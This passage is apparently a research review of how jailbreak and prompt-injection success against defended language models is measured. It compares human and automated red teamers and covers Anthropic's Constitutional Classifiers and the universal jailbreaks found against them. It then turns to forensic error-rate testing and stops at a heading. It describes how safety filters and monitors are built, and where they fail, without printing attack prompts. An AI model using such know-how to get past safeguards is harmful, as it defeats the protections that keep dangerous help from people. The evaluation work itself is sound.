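Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced red teamers attack defended models on 240 harmful tasks. Up to three people tried each task, for at most 30 minutes each. The researchers also ran six automated methods against three of the defences. The table gives the attack success rate as a share of tasks:

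| Defence | People | Best automated method | All six automated methods together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DeRTa, a form of refusal training | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |

People also succeeded on 70.4% of tasks against a fourth defence, for which the developers had reported a rate of 0% under automated attack.

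The automated methods of 2024 were weak by later standards. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded on more than 90% of tasks against most of the defences. Against circuit breakers, an automated attacker succeeded on 100% of tasks from the benchmark that Li and colleagues had used, up from 8% about a year earlier and above the 52% that human attackers had achieved. The test conditions differed, but the size of the change suggests that the low figure from 2024 mostly reflected poor automated attacks.

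People still outperformed an automated search in another part of the same study. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and tested the search on 29 of the same scenarios. The participants collectively succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

In more recent tests, AI attackers have done about as well as people or better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test at OpenAI that gave AI attackers scenarios from the competition. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the people when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did better when it could try attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red, a model trained for red teaming, did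 best.

Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it does not consider. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a range of its past models, using about as much computing power as it uses for a late stage of training its main models. The human participants competed for three weeks and did not know which model they were attacking. But GPT-Red's training cannot fully explain its advantage, because GPT-5.5 had no such training and still beat the participants once it could test its attacks.

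### One attempt or the best of many

An attack success rate depends heavily on what the researchers count. Participants in the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for official judging and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was therefore 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. Measured by the share of models successfully attacked, it was 100%, because each of the 13 models failed at least once.

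Success rates per attempt and per larger unit differ just as widely in other studies. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 paid workers tried to make models break their higher-priority instructions. Each worker received ten pairings of a model and a task type, and one of the models had been hardened against such attempts. Mulla and colleagues report both kinds of rate for users of Crucible, a public hacking site.

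| Study | Successful attempts | Larger units with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 3.2% | 100% of models |
| Mulla and colleagues | 2.0% | 48.8% of user–challenge pairs |
| *IH-Challenge*, original model | 1.5% | 36.2% of tasks |
| *IH-Challenge*, hardened model | 0.4% | 11.7% of tasks |

The two kinds of rate can also give different estimates of how much a defence helps. In *IH-Challenge*, hardening cut the success rate per task to about a third of what it had been, and the rate per attempt to about a quarter. The workers averaged 52 attempts per task against the hardened model, up from 33 before hardening, so the rate per task understates the improvement.

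*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains when two attack success rates can be compared. Each rate estimates an underlying chance of success. Comparing them is meaningful only if both estimate the same kind of chance and do so accurately.

Huang and colleagues reported success on 89% of tasks for their own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method was counted as succeeding on a task if the best-looking of 392 responses was a success, while the older one had a single response. If each response has an independent 1% chance of success, 392 responses will include at least one success 98% of the time. The comparison therefore can't show which method was better.

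Repeating a plain request many times can work about as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreak methods and gave each one to an older model 50 times without a jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88% on that model, though with a different grader, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

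Longer conversations give an attacker similar advantages. In the study by Li and colleagues, about 92% of the successful human attacks on the benchmark tasks took more than one turn, while all six automated methods had only one. Human attackers may have done better because they were human, or because they could respond to the model's replies. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that even a comparison between two automated multi-turn methods is hard to interpret, because the more successful method may have written better prompts, made better decisions about when to retry, or searched for longer.

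On Crucible, users who automated at least part of their work eventually solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. The choice of challenges does not seem to explain the gap, because weighting the published results for each challenge by how often people automated it still gives a manual success rate of about 48%.

Persistence may also explain part of why automated sessions succeeded more often. Mulla and colleagues initially labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and most of those with ten or fewer as manual. They then trained a classifier on these labels, and the number of requests was the most predictive feature. Someone who kept trying was therefore more likely both to succeed and to be classified as automated.

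Giving both sides the same number of attempts would not be fair either, because a machine can make hundreds in the time a person takes to write a few. Equal spending would often favour the machine. Li and colleagues describe human red teaming as orders of magnitude more expensive than the automated attacks of the time. More recently, *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that seven experts worked for 144 hours in total, at a cost of about $20,000. Of the 2,894 prompt-injection strategies they submitted, 386 succeeded against at least one model, or about $52 and 22 minutes of work per success. Comparing them with an automated attacker would be more informative if it had the same $20,000 budget rather than the same 2,894 attempts. Reporting time to failure, as in the injury-classifier study, would also help if the researchers priced the machine's time.

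### A crowd counted as one attacker

Suppose 500 people attack the same task, and each has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that they all fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3%. Over many such tasks, researchers could accurately report either that at least one person succeeds on about 99% of them or that the average person succeeds on about 1%.

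The chance of at least one success also depends on the size of the crowd. It is 63% with 100 people and less than 10% with ten. An automated attacker with a 1% chance of success per run would match the crowd's 99.3% if it had 500 independent runs, so that figure is not evidence that people are better at the task.

The result also depends on the people's chances being independent. If half of all tasks are impossible for everyone and each person has a 2% chance on the rest, the average person still succeeds on 1% of tasks, but the crowd cannot succeed on more than half of them, no matter how many people join. A crowd's success rate reflects how much its members differ as well as how skilled they are.

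The gap between 100% for humans and 69% for the automated search is much less striking given how many attempts each had. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as a human success if any participant succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each one. The search essentially had one run per scenario, with up to 800 queries. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success on every scenario, at least one of four runs would succeed in 99% of scenarios. If the search always failed in the same scenarios, more runs would add nothing. Nasr and colleagues found that results varied a lot between runs and thought extra runs would probably help significantly.

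They also report that people collectively needed fewer queries than the search. That comparison seems to apply the query limit to each participant separately. If so, 300 people with 50 queries each would have made 15,000 queries in total, far more than the search's 800.

Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, a gap that could easily be luck. The search beat the other two people. Nasr and colleagues add that people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, so giving everyone a fixed number of attempts would have produced a more reliable result.

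Pooling also raises the success rate of automated attacks. In the study by Li and colleagues, the best of the six automated methods succeeded on 35% of tasks against DeRTa, but the six together succeeded on 68%. The human lead over the best single method is more than twice the lead over all six combined.

Whether to pool results from different attackers depends on the threat. A public chatbot faces many attackers, and one success may be enough to do harm, especially if the person who finds a working attack shares it. A company worried about one intruder needs to know how likely individual attackers are to succeed. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), which describes an online game that more than a million people have played, treats each player's session as a random draw from a population of attackers. This keeps individual results separate, so researchers can estimate both a typical person's chance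 of success and the chance that at least one person in a crowd succeeds.

Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results. Real attackers may be more like those participants than like the average player of a free game.

### Feedback, prizes and instructions

Human and automated attackers often have different information about their target. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters that detect prompt injections, their automated search received the filter's score and verdict after each attempt. The competition's human participants did not know that a defence might be present. In the study by Li and colleagues, two of the automated methods had access to the model's internal workings, while people saw only a chat window.

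Wallace and colleagues compared an AI attacker that saw the result of each query before writing the next with one that made independent attempts. With the same number of queries, the attacker with feedback succeeded on more tasks, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. An automated attacker without feedback is therefore a poor substitute for a person who has it.

Prizes affect which attacks people submit. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition that offered $200 for the shortest successful attack on a challenge and gave shorter attacks more points. Competitors therefore had a reason to keep shortening an attack that already worked, which raises the share of submissions that succeed.

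Such incentives may explain an odd result. Participants attacked six models with and without each of five defences, and in 17 of these 30 pairings, a larger share of submissions succeeded when the defence was present. With one filter, PromptGuard, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The rates were probably higher because different people attacked the two versions, or because people resubmitted their successes more often to one of them, and not because the defences made so many models easier to attack. Success rates per submission from an open competition are therefore a poor way to judge a defence.

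Attackers' instructions can also change the outcome. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions for AI attackers typically begin by assigning a role, while instructions for people usually begin with an objective and often include rules about what not to do. A study that replaces people with AI will therefore usually change the instructions too.

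To measure how much instructions matter, Feffer and colleagues produced 45 variants of five real sets of instructions, gave them all to the same AI attacker and collected 22,500 attacks on five models. These are the shares of valid attacks that succeeded:

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples of harm | 21.7% |
| Without examples of harm | 14.4% |
| With explicit definitions of harm | 15.1% |
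| Without explicit definitions of harm | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

Changing the type of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, up or down, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). The results for examples and definitions are less certain, because these features varied only between the five original sets, which also differed in other ways. All the attackers were AI models, so the experiment can't show whether people would respond to the same changes.

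### Mistakes in grading

Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and its mistakes can make success rates appear to differ when they do not. If the grader correctly labels a share t of real successes and wrongly labels a share f of failures as successes, a true success rate of a will appear as t·a + f·(1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The grader is 80% accurate on each but makes different kinds of mistakes on them, so their rates appear to be 60% and 46%.

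False successes add up when an attacker makes many attempts. If a grader wrongly marks 2% of failed attempts as successes and its errors are independent, 100 failed attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one false success, compared with 15% for eight failed attempts. Automated sessions on Crucible involved many more attempts than manual ones, so a grader this unreliable would have greatly exaggerated the benefit of automation. Crucible avoided the problem by having users obtain a secret code that its software could verify.

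Other studies used human reviewers to limit such errors. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful automated attacks by hand. Li and colleagues required both a human reviewer and a language model to approve every success. The language model rejected between 6% and 12% of the human attacks that reviewers had approved, so the success rates for human attackers may be slightly too low.

A grader also needs a sensible definition of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that an earlier study had used as examples of prohibited content. Complying would clearly have broken the policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such requests might mean only that the model answered reasonable questions.

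### Testing the three claims

These studies come closest to testing the difficulty claim because they compare attacks from people with attacks from machines. Most measure whether a model complied, not whether a monitor raised a flag, but Nasr and colleagues did test four filters. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model, their automated search succeeded on about 90% or more of tasks against three of the filters and on 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. People also found many successful attacks on the two filters included in the competition.

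PIGuard had the better result, but adding it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%, so some of its resistance probably came from blocking harmless material. A fair comparison would again require the filters to have the same false positive rate.

The "human" attacks also included some made with automated help. One red teamer in the study by Li and colleagues mentioned using another language model to prepare material, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that some competitors may have used scripts. The results therefore can't separate attacks that people wrote alone from those they refined with AI.

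This is an even bigger problem for the claim that a person working with AI does better than either alone. None of these studies compared people, AI and the two together with equal attack budgets. If a crowd beats a machine, that shows only that some people succeed where the machine fails.

The studies offer a little more evidence on the claim that monitors miss human-refined attacks because developers tuned the monitors on model-generated ones. Nasr and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections. A fixed set of attacks succeeded on 2% of tasks, but their automated search succeeded on 96%. Defences can therefore fail badly on unfamiliar attacks even when a machine generates the attacks.

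Training on model-generated attacks may also protect against human ones. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 partly on GPT-Red's attacks, and the model then resisted every human attack from the 2025 competition, including one that was mistakenly graded as a success. But people had written those attacks against older models and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6, which also differed from its predecessors in other ways. New attacks written against GPT-5.6 would be a stronger test. The organisers have held the competition several more times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so they already have access to people who could write such attacks.

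*IH-Challenge* used new attacks, and people still succeeded on 11.7% of tasks against the hardened model. But the study compared a hardened model with an unhardened one, not two models hardened on attacks from different sources.

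## Safeguard classifiers trained on synthetic data and tested by people

Unlike most of the jailbreak studies, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers offer evidence about monitors themselves. The company trained them mainly on examples written by language models, then paid people to attack them for thousands of hours. In a private bounty, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly any harmful question in a given area. In a public challenge soon afterwards, a team found one within a week. Training on synthetic examples can therefore produce a monitor that people struggle to beat, but a high score against automated attacks doesn't show how long people will take to beat it.

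### From written rules to trained filters

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe two filters around a Claude model, one that checks the user's prompt and one that checks the answer. Anthropic built them in five steps:

1. Researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-English list of content to allow and content to block. The list for chemical weapons allows explanations of school chemistry, for example, and blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
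2. A language model trained to help with any request wrote questions covering the whole list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any refusals.
3. Software varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. For the bounty version, a language model also wrote new attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
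4. The researchers added ordinary harmless text from contractors and trained language models to tell the two kinds apart.
5. They set the thresholds, trading missed attacks against false alarms.

The answer filter has to work while the model is still writing, so after each token it estimates the chance that the finished answer will be harmful. It stops the answer as soon as an estimate passes the threshold. Whether it stops an answer therefore depends on the highest estimate so far. Training the filter on that maximum from the start can be unstable, because only one token affects each update. The researchers instead trained it on a mixture, (1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far, and gradually raised ω from 0 to 1.

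The list of permitted topics helped the classifiers catch attacks as well as avoid false alarms. Adding training examples based on it improved their robustness by more than 40%, probably because they learned the line between permitted and prohibited topics more precisely.

### The automated test

To test the classifiers, Sharma and colleagues used software to combine techniques from published jailbreaks, Anthropic's own red teaming and common text transformations. The attacks were aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement of the classifiers (2025), 86% of attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

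The filters raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance, and required 23.7% more computing power. False alarms were much more common on advanced science. The filters flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a benchmark of PhD-level problems, but 1.5% of the chemistry questions in an easier benchmark.

The researchers set aside 5,681 attacks that used methods missing from the training examples, so the filters could not have succeeded just by recognising familiar attacks. But they also chose thresholds according to how many jailbreaks the filters caught, and if they used the set-aside attacks to do this, the score is slightly too good. A bigger limitation is that the attacks were fixed in advance.

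### The private bounty

Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks because an untrained person trying to make a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. If an unguarded model gives the person a 95% chance of success at each step, the whole project succeeds about 8% of the time. For a guarded model, the researchers' assumptions, which are based on the bounty's most successful participant, imply a 77% chance at each step and about a 0.0002% chance for the whole project. The chances would be higher in real projects, since people can ask again after a mistake.

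The bounty ran for two months through HackerOne, which organises such programmes. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which Anthropic summarises as more than 3,000. They knew how the system worked and received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model compared each answer with those of an unguarded model, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as well. A universal jailbreak had to succeed on all ten questions and could earn up to $15,000.

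None of the 113 reports met that standard. Nine contained answers to more than six questions, but when the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report contained answers to more than five. Some of these partial successes were less serious than they looked, because the answers contained the expected terms but were of little use to an attacker. Anthropic paid $95,000 in all.

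The bounty version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A monitor that blocks that much should be hard to get past however its developers trained it, so the bounty is weak evidence that synthetic training in particular made it so. The automated test used a later version with different rules and far fewer false alarms, so its results describe a different monitor.

The researchers replayed a random tenth of the bounty prompts, which allows a rough comparison between the two tests. Of these prompts, 14% succeeded against Claude without the filters and 0.5% succeeded with both filters. The filters therefore stopped about 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, close to the 95% in the automated test. An improved version of the filters that refused only about 1.74% of traffic did even better on the same prompts, but nobody had written the prompts to beat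 that version.

Some participants told Anthropic that they had used other language models to develop their attacks. Those attacks would count as human-refined, but the paper doesn't report how many there were or whether they did better than the rest.

### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration version of the classifiers, which guarded Claude against questions about chemical weapons. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions, and an automated grader told them whether each answer was good enough. In its updated announcement, Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. A chart in the announcement shows that 339 people also passed the first question, so more people may have tried.

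Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, passed them in the last two days. The team used a universal jailbreak, and another participant used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The other two used several jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and it paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

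| | Automated test | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Software combining known techniques | About 183 active participants | 339 participants |
| Estimated effort | Not measured in hours | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Target questions | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Effect on harmless use | 0.38 points more refusals | About 44% of traffic refused | Not reported |
| Total prizes | None | $95,000 | $55,000 |
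| Outcome | 4.4% of attempts succeeded | No universal jailbreak | Four cleared all levels, one with a universal jailbreak |

Several differences could explain why the challenge produced a universal jailbreak and the bounty did not. Challenge participants had two fewer questions to answer and got quick feedback from the grader, while bounty participants usually had one retry after learning which answers had passed. The challenge version was presumably also less likely to block harmless requests, though Anthropic did not publish a refusal rate for it.

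Luck is another possible explanation. Suppose universal jailbreaks turn up at random, on average once every 3,700 hours of work. A 4,720-hour test would then find none about 28% of the time. Even at a rate of one per 1,600 hours, there would be a 5% chance of finding none. These figures are rough, because an expert gets more done in an hour than a beginner, but they show that a single test that finds no jailbreaks can rule out little.

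The automated score was also a poor guide to the risk of a universal jailbreak. If a method had an independent 4.4% chance of success on each question, it would succeed on all eight about once in 70 billion tries. The winning team found a method that worked on all eight because success on different questions isn't independent. A method that exploits a weakness in a filter can work on many questions, even if such methods are rare among the attacks in a test set.

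Sharma and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks in the automated test. No single transformation of the text got answers to all ten questions, which they took as a sign that the filters protected against such jailbreaks. That conclusion proved too optimistic in the challenge, which apparently used similar filters but let people search for new methods.

Neither Anthropic's account nor HackerOne's mentions whether the participants used AI tools, so people could have written the winning attacks entirely by themselves or with a great deal of AI help.

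### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs by offering further bounties of up to $35,000. They defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

| Design | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
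|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The separate filters, a new implementation of the 2025 design, looked weaker than before. Testers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every question, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. They found only one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with the prompt, and it took 100 hours.

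Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two classifiers in sequence. Experts outside the programme did, though it took "substantial effort and automated tools". This is the clearest case in Anthropic's reports of people using automation to beat a defence that had survived a bounty. But the paper does not report how many hours these experts spent or describe their tools, so readers cannot tell whether they succeeded because of the automation or their expertise.

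The final design has the best record. In an estimated 1,736 hours, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the design adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. Still, 1,736 hours is well under half the estimated length of the 2025 bounty. By the same rough calculation as before, finding none in that time is consistent with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 580 hours.

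The low vulnerability rate is also less conclusive than it looks. If the final design were as vulnerable as the separate filters, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the two designs' 14 vulnerabilities in it, because it received fewer queries. Pooling the three newer designs gives somewhat better evidence of improvement. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to those designs, compared with 13 in 695,000 to the separate filters. A difference that large in favour of the newer designs would arise by chance only about 5% of the time.

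Another drawback of counting vulnerabilities per query is that a tester who scripts thousands of weak attempts lowers the rate without making the system any safer. Anthropic also changed the questions, prizes and instructions between campaigns. Some of those changes probably helped the attackers, because testers of the later designs got sample questions with the grading criteria.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red teamers. When each monitor was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe missed harmful answers in about 1.4% of the exchanges. Averaging the probe's output with that of a separate classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers. The probe and the classifier made fewer of the same errors than two separate classifiers did.

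### Expert time in government tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests related to biological weapons, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer, but it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

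The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. A model could also be well defended against requests about biology and much weaker against other requests. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others took about five hours.

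Results from 2026 are similar for computer crime. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version.

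According to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's safety report, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 was released, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

The institute's figure of seven hours isn't directly comparable to the 1,736 hours that people spent on Anthropic's final design. The institute reports the time its own experts took to succeed, while Anthropic's total includes the time of everyone who failed. The closest comparison is the 30 hours reported by the one successful tester, whose attack wasn't universal. The institute's experts have also practised on more than 30 systems, so their times reflect experience that most bounty participants lack.

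The UK AI Security Institute's hours may include work done with AI tools, since the section of its report on safeguards doesn't mention whether the experts used them. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Star, describes the institute's team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to one unnamed system until it gave way. In February 2026, the institute also announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program runs unattended, "expert time" could fall even though the attack uses far more computing.

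FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) avoids part of this problem by estimating costs in money. It compared the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Reliably jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't necessarily conflict with the government's findings, since OpenAI had blocked the attacks found before release and the two teams may have had very different budgets.

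### Does synthetic training carry over to people?

Successful testers typically reported spending more than 24 hours on a high-risk attack, even against classifiers that refused less than 0.1% of real traffic. This is evidence against the strongest form of the tuning claim, that a monitor tuned on machine-written attacks learns little more than the habits of machine writing. If that were true, people should have beaten the classifiers almost at once.

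Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate filters with an exchange classifier and trained both designs on synthetic data. They used no special training for the exchange classifier. They took the kind of classifier that had checked prompts and gave it the answers as well. The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities halved, but the new design had only two, so the drop could easily be due to chance. If the improvement is real, it came from giving the classifier more of the conversation rather than from adding human attacks to its tuning set.

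But resistance for tens of hours is modest if one success can give an attacker access to a whole area of dangerous knowledge. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests may overfit to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular red teaming by people. Anthropic later found that an automated attacker could match its bounty participants. This suggests that better automated tests might expose some of the same weaknesses, but it does not show that automated and human attackers find the same ones.

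None of these studies compared a classifier tuned on human attacks with one tuned only on synthetic attacks, with the same design and false positive rate, so we don't know whether human examples would have prevented the failures. The successor may have been trained partly on human examples. For their test on recorded exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues used only red teamers "whose exchanges were never used for classifier training", which implies that other red teamers' exchanges were. They don't report how many, or what difference those exchanges made.

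## How to test a monitor against human-refined attacks

A developer can measure how much tuning contributes to a monitor's misses by comparing two versions that differ only in their tuning sets. Easy attacks, lenient scoring or a few unusual attackers could distort the result. Forensic scientists have faced the same problems when measuring how often fingerprint and firearms examiners make mistakes.

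### How forensic laboratories measure error

Forensic laboratories check their examiners with proficiency tests, which use evidence whose true source the organisers know. In an open test, the examiners know it is a test. In a blind test, the organisers disguise the evidence as an ordinary case. Real cases can't replace either kind, because most errors in them never come to light. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases, a figure that assumed the FBI had discovered every mistake. PCAST, a council of scientists who advised the US president, cited this example in a 2016 report on forensic evidence.

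The first large study of fingerprint examiners, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), was an open test. In it, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs. Each pair had a latent print, the kind a person leaves by accident, and one taken under controlled conditions. To make the non-matching pairs difficult, the researchers searched a database of 58 million people for similar prints. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different sources, or about 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same source, and 85% of them made that mistake at least once.

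A successor study with a larger database found similar rates. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues analysed 14,224 responses from 156 examiners. False matches made up 0.2% of responses to non-matching pairs, and false exclusions 4.2% of responses to matching pairs. Each examiner received 20 matching and 80 non-matching pairs. To and Cuellar note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (2026) that the examiners did not know this proportion. One participant made most of the false matches. Without that person, the false-match rate would have been about half as high or lower.

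Error rates can also differ greatly between studies. PCAST compared the 2011 results with a test by the Miami-Dade police, in which examiners declared 42 false matches in 995 comparisons that ended in a definite answer, or 4.2%. Allowing for chance, PCAST concluded that the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306 in the 2011 study and 1 in 18 in the Miami-Dade study. The Miami-Dade researchers suspected that 35 of the 42 errors were clerical. PCAST objected to leaving those out, because researchers who remove errors after seeing the results can make almost any method look good.

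### Easy tests and inconclusive answers

Examiners usually know when they are taking a proficiency test, and critics complain that the commercial tests are too easy. PCAST quotes the president of Collaborative Testing Services, the leading American provider, as saying, "Easy tests are favored by the community." *Latent Print Proficiency Testing*, by Gardner, Kelley and Pan, found that one fingerprint test used high-quality prints and that examiners considered it relatively easy.

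The company's firearms tests usually produce error rates of 1% or less, but *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes an exception from 2023. Examiners compared four bullets with others from a known gun, and none of the four came from that gun. One came from a plainly different type of gun, and 98% of examiners ruled it out. On the other three, 19% of the answers were false matches. Some participants had assumed that at least one bullet had to match.

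Nearly half of the answers on those three bullets were "inconclusive", so the error rate depends on how those answers count. These rates follow from the published totals of 161 false matches, 272 correct exclusions and 407 inconclusive answers:

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Counted in the total but not as errors | 19% |
| Left out | 37% |
| Counted as errors | 68% |

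The company accepted both "inconclusive" and "exclusion" as correct. "Inconclusive" was the most common answer, and the company partly bases its scoring on what most examiners say. That can be reasonable for a badly damaged bullet, but a weakness shared by most examiners would not show up as an error.

Researchers disagree about how to count inconclusive decisions in an error rate. In a handwriting study, examiners wrongly attributed samples to the same writer in 114 of 3,713 decisions, or 3.1%. Kukucka (2022) argued in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* for leaving out the inconclusive decisions, which raises the rate to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Kukucka* that they had counted inconclusive decisions as neither errors nor successes, and had also reported the rate without them.

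Dividing false matches by all examinations measures how often an examination produces a false match, but a juror deciding whether to believe a declared match needs the rate among definite answers. PCAST uses an imaginary method to show the danger of confusing the two rates. The method gives 990 inconclusive results, 10 false matches and no correct answers, so its error rate is 1% of all examinations even though every definite answer is wrong.

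### Blind tests in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center began blind testing in 2015. A quality team separate from the laboratory sections invents cases and submits them through the same channels as police evidence. By the end of 2018, the team had submitted 973 cases and analysts had completed 901, all satisfactorily (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). Analysts recognised 51 as tests, some because the handwriting on the forms was suspiciously neat and others because the fingerprints were too good. The laboratory wanted analysts to report such clues, so it gave them a gift card for a correct guess and charged them $1 for a wrong one.

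A case could count as "satisfactory" even if the laboratory had missed the right answer, because an examiner could not have made the match if the fingerprint database failed to list the right person as a candidate. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025) summarises a study of 376 prints that the Houston team placed in 144 blind cases. Examiners made no false matches, but they reported no match for 41% of the prints even though the source was in the database.

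The search software caused most of those failures. It listed the right person among its top ten candidates only 41.7% of the time, and examiners missed only two matches when it returned the right candidate. If examiners had only compared ready-made pairs, the test could not have detected the software's failures. Missed matches were also more common with poorer prints, occurring for 28% of good prints, 43% of middling ones and 52% of poor ones.

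Houston's firearms tests had a similar pattern. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl et al., 2022) reports no false matches or false exclusions in 51 cases. However, examiners gave inconclusive answers in 225 of the 529 comparisons for which the laboratory knew whether the items came from the same gun, including 74% of comparisons between items from different guns and 31% of those between items from the same gun. The laboratory had deliberately made some comparisons difficult, so many of these answers may have been justified. But a score that never counts an inconclusive answer as an error can't distinguish a careful examiner from one who avoids hard decisions.

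### What carries over to monitors

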